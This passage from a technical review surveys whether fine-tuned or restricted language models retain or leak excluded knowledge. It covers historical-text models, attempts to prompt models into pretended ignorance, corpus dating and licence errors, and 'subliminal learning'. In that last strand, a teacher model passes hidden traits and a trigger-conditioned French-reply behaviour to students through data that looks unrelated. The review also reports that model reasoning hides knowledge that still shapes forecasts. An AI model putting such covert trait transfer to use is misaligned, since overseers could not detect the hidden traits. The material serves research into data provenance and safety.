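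An adapter limits the change further. In the earlier LoRA example, where W became W + BA, any input x for which Ax = 0 gives the same output as before. Because A has only 16 rows, such inputs fill at least 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. Old knowledge can still degrade, because changing one layer's output changes the next layer's input. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA preserved performance outside the target subject better than full fine-tuning, but learned less about the subject itself. But *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial drop in older skills with ordinary LoRA.

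How much a model retains also depends on what the new data teaches. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions that it could already answer reliably and 8,000 that it could not. They tested it on a separate set of questions that it had also answered reliably before fine-tuning. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy finished at 96%. LoRA did little better than full fine-tuning here.

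Most of the forgetting happened because new facts resembled old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million new facts about random codes instead of names caused almost no forgetting. This fits the formula above if similar names depend on overlapping weights. The vendor's articles might therefore corrupt what the model knew about drugs with similar names without affecting what it knew about football. Even in the bad case, the model kept nearly four-fifths of the old facts. However, the test covered only facts it had known firmly, and weaker knowledge may be more fragile.

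*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports heavier losses. Before fine-tuning, a model could correctly give the identifier codes for 43 terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do. It lost 24 of them during fine-tuning. Terms in the new data were 90% less likely to degrade than terms outside it, so a model can lose a fact that the new data never mentions. The sample of 43 terms is small, and the codes look so alike that they may be unusually easy to confuse.

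Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 combinations of model and further training. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. The researchers caution that a newly wrong answer may only mean that the knowledge has become harder to elicit. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports this caution with its finding that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B store facts in almost identical places.

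Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), Kocyigit and Yildirim planted five copies of the questions from a maths test and a coding test near the start of a 25-billion-token training run, and trained matching models on the same data without those questions. After more than 23 billion further clean tokens, the two groups scored about the same. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on clean practice questions, and the models that had seen the tests pulled ahead again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points. The lead is small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs, but the models had apparently retained something from the planted questions through about 460 times as much text as the vendor's articles contain. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues likewise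 found that fine-tuning on public-domain novels brought back text from other, copyrighted books that the models had learned in pretraining.

### Old knowledge in a new style

Fine-tuning can also change which part of its knowledge a model draws on. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus, including works by Ptolemy and Aristotle. Another language model then labelled 560 passages each from the original and fine-tuned models. The share that explained the sky in premodern terms, such as celestial spheres and epicycles, rose from about a third to 65% after fine-tuning. The share that clearly supported a moving Earth or a central Sun fell from 21% to 3%.

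The fine-tuned model seems to have retained much of its knowledge of Copernican astronomy. When it used a modern framework, it supported the modern view 67% of the time, almost the same as the original model's 69%. When it used a premodern framework, it clearly put the Earth at the centre about 24% of the time, also about the same as before. Geocentric passages still doubled overall, from 8% to 16%, mainly because the model used the premodern framework more often (65.4% of passages, of which 23.5% were clearly geocentric, or about 15% of the total). Doubling the fine-tuning from 500 to 1,000 steps made very little difference.

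In one example, the fine-tuned model was prompted for the cause of the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac, and it wrote in convincing period prose that the cause was the Earth's motion. However, within the premodern framework, the share of passages expressing the modern view fell from 13% to 2%, mostly because the model became vaguer.

A sentence about a moving Earth is weak evidence of leakage by itself. De Bernardis trained small models from random weights on text stripped of references to heliocentrism, and they mentioned a moving Earth in 6% to 8% of passages. The filter may have missed some references, or the models may have recombined unrelated phrases. A leakage test therefore needs to measure how often a model trained without the excluded data produces similar sentences.

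### The most direct test: 1750 to 1940

Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They divided books from Project Gutenberg into five periods between 1750 and 1940 and took 10 million training tokens from each. For each period, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B with a DoRA adapter and trained a 345-million-parameter model from scratch on the same books. The models trained from scratch come close to meeting the retraining standard, except that they are much smaller than Llama3-8B.

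The test used example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which records when each sense of a word first appeared. The researchers chose sentences with the relevant word at or near the end and removed that word. For example, "I tried to call the operator but the phone was…" tests a sense of "dead" from 1882. A model passes an item if the missing word is among its 100 most probable one-word completions. After removing sentences with words too rare in any period, the researchers had about 14,600 items.

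For a given model, let T be the items whose sense had appeared by the last year of its period, F the items whose sense appeared later, and C the items that the model passes. Then:

- leakage = |C ∩ F| / |F|
- recall = |C ∩ T| / |T|
- recall-normalised leakage = leakage / recall

Leakage alone penalises a model for being good at English, because a strong model can complete some sentences from context even if it was never trained on the new sense. Dividing by recall adjusts for this ability.

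As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 items have senses from 1820 or earlier and 2,000 have later ones. A model fine-tuned for 1750–1820 passes 8,000 of the older items and 1,200 of the later ones, so its recall is 0.8 and its leakage is 0.6. The scratch model passes 4,000 and 400, so its recall is 0.4 and its leakage is 0.2. The fine-tuned model's raw leakage is three times as high, but its normalised leakage (leakage divided by recall) is only one and a half times as high, at 0.75 against 0.5. The rest of the difference comes from the fine-tuned model's greater general ability.

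In the real experiment, the fine-tuned models leaked more than the scratch models even after this correction. The correction is imperfect because a better model may not improve on old and new senses in proportion. The researchers also took a published model of the same design and size as their scratch models, already pretrained on 10 million tokens of general text, and fine-tuned it on each period. This model also leaked more than the scratch models, which size cannot explain.

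One item ends with the police towing a car to "a car…", and the answer is "pound", in a sense that dates from 1970. The Llama model fine-tuned on books from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first. The model trained from scratch for the same period did not rank it in the top 100 in any of three training runs. Those books could not describe a place for impounded cars, so the fine-tuned model almost certainly got the answer from pretraining.

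The other sentence mentions someone who "won three gold and a…", where the answer is "silver" in the sense of a silver medal, a usage that dates from 1960. The fine-tuned model again ranked it first, but the scratch model also gave it an average rank of about 12, presumably because "gold" and "silver" are associated in any century. Both items count towards raw leakage, but only "pound" is good evidence of it. The scratch model also ranked "line" 14th in "the end of the line", a phrase that never occurs in its training text and uses a sense of "line" from 1948. Some leakage by this measure is therefore normal even for a model with no access to later text.

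The fine-tuned models could also hide historical change. One item used "cholera" for a disease of pigs. The model trained from scratch on the earliest period gave the word an average rank of 12. Results for the next three periods were mixed, and the scratch model for the latest period did not rank it in the top 100. Fittschen and colleagues connect this drop with the narrowing of "cholera" to a particular human disease. The fine-tuned models ranked the word between 11th and 19th in every period, and the original Llama ranked it 8th.

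The slices probably included some books from outside their date ranges, because a language model supplied the dates, and in a check it came within ten years only 81% of the time. Later books in an early slice would tend to raise the leakage of the model trained from scratch, so these errors probably make the difference between the two kinds of model look smaller than it is.

The models trained from scratch had cleaner knowledge than the fine-tuned models but were less fluent. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scratch models scored between 0.70 and 0.74, and the fine-tuned models scored between 0.81 and 0.84 for the periods after 1820. The original Llama scored 0.82, so fine-tuning on old books did little harm to its modern grammar. The scratch models took about half as long to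 train, but their English would be too poor for most customers. These models were small, however, and other researchers have since trained much larger ones on historical text alone.

### A test that a leaking model can pass

Fittschen and colleagues needed access to the models' word probabilities. A customer is more likely to judge a model by its answers, either by reading them or by having another program do so. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried both human and automated readers and got very different results.

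Researchers trained a program to estimate when a passage was written. They had several models continue passages from books of 1905–1914, then compared the estimated dates with those for real text from the period. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o, prompted with the date and a sample passage, scored 0.310, and including twenty samples in the prompt didn't help. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002. A model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006, so judged by estimated dates, the fine-tuned modern model matched the period at least as closely.

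For the second experiment, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus rather than poor nutrition. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these passages, always holding out the ones used to test it. Expert readers then tried to pick the real answer to each question from four unlabelled ones.

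The readers picked the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of the two ordinary models the remaining 14%. If the fine-tuned model had been indistinguishable from a period author, readers would have picked its answers as often as the real passages. Counting only the cases in which they picked one of these two, they chose the real passage 65% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, but the experts still mistook the model's answer for the real passage fairly often.

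The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because they used different fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini, the second trained on only about 200 examples. The readers may also have noticed a chatbot's phrasing rather than modern knowledge. Human judgement was also imprecise. In an earlier trial, three experts who marked single answers as plausible or anachronistic for 1914 agreed 79% of the time and often had to look things up.

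Even so, the results show why a verifier should be careful with a coarse test. The date judge probably relied on broad features of style, which fine-tuning changes quickly, so a model can pass such a test while keeping most of its later knowledge.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. One score measures how well an answer's style fits the intended date, and another measures how closely the answer resembles human writing of the period. A third, for generation, measures whether the content of a longer answer suits a particular writer or setting, on a scale set so that real passages average 90.

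| Model | Fit to date | Resemblance to human period writing | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 11.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 88.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 23.7 | 71.4 |
| Talkie 1930, instruction-tuned | 87.7 | 32.1 | 32.9 |

Talkie was pretrained only on text from before 1931, while GPT-6 Astra knows about the modern world. Yet GPT-6 Astra scores higher on fit to date with only a prompt, so using this score to test isolation would rank the two models in the wrong order. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 does very well on both style scores but falls well short of real passages on content. Its content score doesn't measure leakage directly, because fine-tuning also made the model worse at some tasks. For example, its score on questions that asked it to fill in missing text dropped from 65.6 to 38.9.

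### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A developer could skip fine-tuning and simply tell a model to answer as if its training had stopped on a certain date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. They used three kinds of question:

- Factual questions ask directly about something that changed, such as who the US president is. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time.
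- Word-meaning questions ask for a definition from before a newer sense took over. With a cutoff of 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70%.
- Causal questions ask about something that a later event affected, without mentioning that event. The success rate was only about 19.2%.

In one causal question, the cutoff is 2018 and the model must say when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the games until 2021. A direct question about the pandemic would show the model what to suppress, but here the model has to work out for itself that "2021" depends on something it should not know.

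The success rates for facts and word meanings may be inflated, because a factual answer counted as a success if the model switched to the other of two options, and a definition counted if it moved even slightly closer to the old meaning. Models trained to reason at length did much better on the causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%.

Better instructions also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff in one short sentence and then recall a few relevant facts with their dates before answering. On causal questions, under a stricter rule that required the correct answer as of the cutoff, Llama-3.3-70B rose from 39.0% to 58.6% and GPT-4o from 50.5% to 66.4%, which still left about a third of GPT-4o's answers wrong. The starting scores are higher than in the earlier study partly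 because the researchers kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff. GPT-4o did worse when asked to think step by step, scoring 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning introduced later events.

Asai and colleagues also built a simpler test from 900 historical events. The prompt gives the model a cutoff between zero and nine years before the event and asks whether an event of that name has ever occurred. With the best prompt, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered "no" 89.5% of the time, up from 72.0% with the basic instruction. The correct answer is always "no", so a model that denied every event would score 100%. Even so, about one answer in ten confirmed an event that the cutoff should have ruled out.

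Forecasting is a harder test because knowledge can improve a prediction without appearing in the answer. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. Some questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and others after the latest. The researchers told the models to use no information from after 1 January 2023 and scored each forecast by (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

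Human forecasters found the two groups of questions almost equally difficult, so the models should have done about equally well on both if the instruction had worked. It closed only 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%, possibly because famous events appear so often in training data.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because the later questions were settled at least two years after the pretend cutoff. Even a model that kept to the cutoff would be predicting further ahead on those questions and would do worse on them. Comparing models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that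 were new to both, the two models had similar scores.

Li and colleagues found larger gaps in reasoning models than in others. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, but the two tests measure different things. A model may reason its way to "2020" for the Olympics when given two options, yet still assign a real event a probability of 80% when a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would say 50%. All nine models are at least a year old, and newer ones may follow the instruction more closely and so withhold knowledge better. But neither this instruction nor one to answer only from supplied documents changes the model's weights.

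Reading a model's reasoning does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found no reference to events after the cutoff in about 98% of the reasoning from ordinary models and 99% from reasoning models, but the forecasts still benefited from knowledge that the reasoning never mentioned.

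## Training the whole model on approved data

A developer can avoid leftover knowledge by starting from random weights and training only on approved data. If all the training data really is approved, the provenance claim is true by definition, but this is hard to confirm. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so the developer relies on catalogue dates and licence labels, some of which are wrong. The base model also needs further training before it can hold a conversation, and developers often use other models to help with this, which were trained on excluded data.

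Models limited to historical text are again a useful test case, because a description of an event after the cutoff shows that the training data included later text. This check doesn't work for models trained on licensed text, because a description of an event doesn't show whether its source was licensed.

### False dates

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest historical model they know of. Its developers pretrained the 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works from 1930 and earlier are out of copyright in the United States. They filtered the corpus with a classifier that detects anachronistic sequences of words, to catch modern documents with false dates and old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

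Some later text got through the filter. In reply to a question about who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. The developers' page is inconsistent about which version gave this answer. Levine and colleagues credit it to the 13-billion-weight model in a caption but cite it in the main text as evidence about an earlier 7-billion-weight version. They also report that the larger model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so later text reached that model in either case. They call such models "contamination-free by construction", which is true only to the extent that the filter works.

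Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced some leaks to their probable sources. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They removed library stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and editors' credits, and built the model's token list from the corpus to keep out modern vocabulary. TypewriterLM still dated the Czechoslovak republic to 1918, probably because of a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The catalogue may list a serial's later volumes under the year of its first issue, so these passed the filter as works of 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

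The leaked answer dated the founding of the republic to 27 November, but the volume gives 18 October, so searching the corpus for the model's exact date would have missed the source.

Catalogue dates were no more reliable in a Polish corpus with a cutoff of 1918. Before training on it, Kocur (2026, *Wieszcz-XIX*) searched about 298,000 documents for later names and years and for modern copyright notices. The word "Hitler" appeared in 331 of them. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, including 418 that were only duplicates. A separate check of nearly 4,000 uploads from outside the Polish digital libraries found 13 scans from a collection of modern editions, and the date field had flagged none of them.

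Searching for later words also produces false alarms. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopaedia. A filter strict enough to catch every later document would delete a lot of genuine period text. Kocur found that eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s remained even after this audit, because one library sorts its texts by literary period and does not date translations. Kocur estimates that later text from that library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the final corpus.

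The software that transcribes old pages can introduce later information too. Conventional software makes so many errors that training on its output gave Levine and colleagues only 30% of the performance they got from human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. Newer systems built on vision-language models are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts, so a corpus could contain later information even if the developer excluded every later document.

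### Two tests for later knowledge

Luo and colleagues tested historical models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Their surprise test measures how improbable a short description of an event and its year is under the model, in bits per byte:

surprise = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

For a modern Llama model, this figure was roughly the same for events of every period. For the base version of TypewriterLM, it averaged 1.24 for events up to the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. For the base version of Talkie, it rose from 1.14 to about 1.6. Both models clearly contain much less information about the years after their cutoffs, but a small leak would barely change the average. If leaked data lowered TypewriterLM's figure to 1.24 for 1% of the later events, its average for later events would fall by less than 0.004.

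The recall test consists of questions about what an event was and when it happened. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern model, selected the 1,744 questions it could answer and graded the historical models' answers. Under the strict rule, an answer needs the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed rule requires only the detail. The table gives relaxed scores for Talkie, TypewriterLM and two smaller historical models, GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM. The last column divides recall of later events by recall of earlier events to correct for general ability. Fittschen and colleagues used the same correction for word senses.

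| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 0.017 |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 0.030 |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.015 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0 |

TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score on later events means very little, because it also recalls almost nothing about earlier ones. Talkie recalls the most later events, but TypewriterLM recalls more relative to what it knows. This comparison is based on about nine answers from Talkie and seven from TypewriterLM, too few to rank them. Some of those answers may also be lucky guesses.

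Under the strict rule, TypewriterLM leaked knowledge about one later event, and Talkie leaked none. But Talkie had dated the New Deal to 1933 in an earlier run of the same test, and its developers had published the Roosevelt answer. Asking each question only once can therefore miss knowledge that another attempt would reveal.

The recall tests that He and colleagues ran on ChronoGPT, the family of yearly models for economists, were narrower. Twenty-six versions completed sentences about six well-known events, such as the public health crisis of 2003 (SARS). The models got 76 of 80 completions right when the event fell within their data, and none of 76 when it came later. Because the tests covered only six events, they would miss a leak about anything else.

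### Teaching a historical model to converse

Developers teach a base model to answer questions by fine-tuning it on example instructions and replies. Modern people or models wrote nearly all the existing examples.

He and colleagues set out a formal condition that they call a no-training-leakage contract. For every text r,

Pr(r is in the training data | r is in the test data) / Pr(r is in the training data) = 1

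In other words, learning that a text is in the test should not change the probability that the model trained on it. The developers try to meet this condition by using only training text from before the cutoff and only test text from after it. (Both probabilities are then zero, so their ratio is strictly undefined, but the intention is clear.) They rely on publication dates for the pretraining text and on screening by GPT-4.1 for the fine-tuning examples, about 425,000 of which passed.

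The contract covers texts, but information from after the cutoff can reach the model without the texts it came from, for example through fine-tuning examples that GPT-3 wrote. The condition is therefore enough for an economist who wants to rule out that the model memorised the test, but not for one who needs a model independent of everything written after the cutoff.

Talkie's developers began with instructions and replies drawn from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers and trained Talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. The average rating on a separate set of prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. The developers acknowledge that using Claude shaped Talkie's behaviour anachronistically.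 After the judging stage, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in listicles. The developers hope that later historical models will be good enough to act as judges.

In *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Willison (2026) uses the term "vegan models" for models trained entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright data. Willison thinks Talkie's base model qualifies but the chat version does not, because Claude helped produce it.

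The recall scores suggest that this help added few later facts. Relaxed recall rose from 8.8% in the base model to 53.3% in the chat version for earlier events, and from 0.3% to 0.9% for later ones. If Claude had taught Talkie much about the years after 1930, recall of later events should have risen faster than recall of earlier ones. More probably, fine-tuning made it easier to retrieve what was already in the weights, including the leaks. But this is weak evidence, because the model recalled only about three later events before tuning and nine after.

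Luo and colleagues imposed a stricter rule on TypewriterLM. For a source passage p from before the cutoff, they accepted a reply y only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the reply also had to appear in the passage. A program checked each reply, allowing for changes of word ending and scanning errors, and discarded those that failed. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and people reviewed them. The researchers then fine-tuned TypewriterLM to write instructions for existing replies, which produced 287,860 further examples after another language model had removed the poor ones.

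This rule blocks modern names and terms, but old words can express a modern idea. A medical passage from 1905 might mention smoking, cancer, lungs and causes in separate sentences. A modern model could combine them into "smoking is a cause of cancer of the lungs", and the reply would pass even though doctors established this decades later. Modern models also influenced which examples were kept. The rule is still much stricter than a general instruction to sound old-fashioned, because a program can check it word by word.

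Restricting the training data doesn't seem to have reduced quality much. GPT-1900's developer had used replies that modern models wrote freely. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the version of TypewriterLM tuned on the small set beat GPT-1900 46.5% of the time, and the other version beat it 42.0% of the time. However, GPT-1900 has fewer than half as many weights as TypewriterLM, so its smaller size may hide some of the loss in quality.

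### False licences

A corpus of licensed text has the same weakness, because licence labels, like dates, can be wrong. The best-known open example is the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text released in 2025. Levine and colleagues say it is one of the projects they drew on. Suppose someone copies a textbook chapter onto a website and marks the whole site as free to reuse. The label is false because that person did not own the chapter, but it looks the same as a true one. The builders of the Common Pile call this "license laundering", and they left out some sources whose labels they did not trust.

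False licences are harder to detect than false dates. The word "Hitler" in a document supposedly from 1890 shows that the date is wrong, but a textbook chapter may contain nothing to show that the uploader had no right to share it. To detect the false licence, someone has to recognise the text and know who owns it.

KL3M's developers relied mainly on government, court and regulatory documents, whose legal status is usually easier to establish but which cover a narrower range of subjects and styles.

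Many documents have no clear label. In Kocur's corpus, 84% of the Internet Archive text comes with a public-domain statement from the library that holds it. Another 8% has a weaker assertion from whoever scanned it, and nearly 8% has neither. Most of this text is probably out of copyright because of its age, but a developer who promised a documented right to every file could not include it. Whether a document counts as approved also depends on the claim. Kocur found 79 translations that are still in copyright but that a library publishes under free licences. A developer could include them in a licensed corpus, but not in one claimed to contain only text from before 1919.

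### What restricted models can do

A model trained on a restricted corpus is usually weaker. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing as Talkie. Talkie scored lower on standard tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in tests of knowledge. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

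HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short passage, and guessing scores 25%. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, TypewriterLM scored 36.1%, Talkie 49.8% and the modern Qwen3-4B 65.9%. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with about an eighth of Talkie's weights, scored 48.8%. Part of the gap between Talkie and Qwen3-4B comes from the modern wording of the questions. When the researchers rewrote about 2,000 questions in older prose about everyday activities, Talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B only 54.0%, but Talkie has about three times as many weights as Qwen3-4B.

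Licensed modern text is easier to work with than scanned books. Two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, were trained on openly licensed text from the Common Pile, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as the first two generations of Llama at the same size and with similar amounts of training. This shows that a capable general model can be trained on openly licensed text, but those Llama models date from 2023, and the Comma models are far behind current unrestricted ones. Such a base model could make the medical vendor's provenance claim defensible, though its answers would probably be worse.

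### Pictures and text from other models

Adobe's Firefly shows how excluded data can affect a licensed corpus through AI-generated images. Adobe trained Firefly largely on Adobe Stock, its own library of licensed images. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that AI-generated images made up about 5% of Firefly's training images and that some came from Midjourney, a rival generator trained on images from the web. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock and licensed them to Adobe. Adobe said its moderators had checked them for features such as trademarks and recognisable characters.

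Adobe's agreements may well have covered every picture it used. But artists whose work helped train Midjourney never agreed to its use, and that work could have slightly influenced Firefly through Midjourney's images. Whether Firefly was "trained only on licensed images" therefore depends on whether the claim also covers the data used to train Midjourney, as Fairly Trained's rules require.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Such a trait is harder to see in the data than what a Midjourney picture depicts.

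*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators, which leaves 10,000 examples. They fine-tune a "student" on these without the instruction about cats, then ask it for its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. The student often names cats far more than it did before fine-tuning.

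In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 lists of numbers for each teacher. When asked about an animal it loved, the original model named a cat 8% of the time. Students of the teacher that loved cats did so 42% of the time, but so did students of a teacher that hated cats, 39% of the time. In this case the numbers passed on the topic but mostly not the teacher's attitude towards it.

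A short calculation suggests why this works when teacher and student share a base model. Suppose that fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by changing the base weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. The student still has the weights θ₀. On a prompt about numbers, the two models' outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

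Δ = η Jᵀ J δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖², which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the trait itself will transfer. If the student has a different base model, δ has no particular meaning for its weights.

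*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that skills can pass this way. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the researchers removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student with the same base model reached 59.8% after training on the answers. In a similar experiment with different adapter settings, the student reached 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts stayed at 26.6%.

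The researchers also trained Nemotron, which has a different base model from the Qwen teacher, on the teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, but reached 80.9% when they taught it the task directly. This agrees with Cloud and colleagues' finding that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

The student could already count letters, but only weakly. To test whether new information can pass from teacher to student, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that could not have been in the pretraining data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0, the teacher reached 0.92 and the student 0.38. A simple linear formula fitted to the task's own examples reached 0.27. The student succeeded only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities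 for up to 32 possible next tokens at each step. It scored 0 when it trained on ordinary text from the teacher.

Ordinary outputs can still carry some new information. The same researchers trained a teacher model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on 4.5 million lists of numbers from the teacher replied in French to at most 17.0% of such prompts. It never did so when the prompt contained a man's name or no name. It needed 50 times as many lists as students trained on the probabilities, which averaged 23.5%.

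The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the adapter and disappears with full fine-tuning. A preference for cats transferred best with a rank-8 adapter and a preference for eagles with a rank-64 adapter, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the standard system prompt appeared in both training and testing, but in 12.9% when it appeared only in training. Amjith and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues also trained their students with adapters, so their results don't contradict the finding about full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues ran many of their experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

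Using a different base model may not give complete protection. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an online post, reports passing a positive attitude towards New York City, Catholicism or Stalin between model families. The experiments used normal-looking text instead of numbers, and such text may contain faint hints of an attitude that any model could learn. This mechanism could differ from the one in the calculation above, but it would matter just as much to a developer who relied on reading the text to check it.

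Talkie and Claude have different base models, so the obvious concern for Talkie is what Claude openly wrote in their conversations. Two models are more likely to share a base when the same company builds both. Suppose a firm builds a clean base model, fine-tunes one copy on Bank A's files, and has that copy write general practice exercises to train a second copy for Bank B. Nobody has shown that a particular confidential fact can pass through such exercises, and the failure with the random network suggests that it would be difficult. Still, deleting every mention of Bank A from the exercises would not rule it out. The firm could avoid the problem by having the untouched base model write the exercises. Its records would then need to show which model wrote each generated document and everything that model had been trained on.

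## Locating and removing pretrained knowledge after training

Pretraining a clean base model is expensive and usually gives a weaker result. A developer might therefore prefer to keep an ordinary base model, find what it learned from excluded data, and take that out. Whether this can work depends on three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Knowledge is readable if an observer can work it out from the network's internal activity.
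- It is causally used if changing that activity changes the model's answers.
- It is removable if a developer can delete it from the weights without damaging knowledge that should stay.

None of these guarantees the next. A hospital's electricity meter shows when the operating theatres are busy, but disconnecting the meter doesn't stop any operations. The theatres depend on their power cable, but nobody can safely cut it if it also supplies intensive care.

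A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds to a running list of numbers for every token. Many of these additions come from neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the input, called its activation, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the running list. A model with 7 billion weights may have more than 450,000 neurons.

### Tracing and editing single facts

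In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model handles a fact, and ROME, a method for overwriting one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain the tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researcher runs the model normally and saves its internal activity. In a second run, random noise added to the words "Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies a piece of the saved activity into the noisy run and measures how much of the probability returns:

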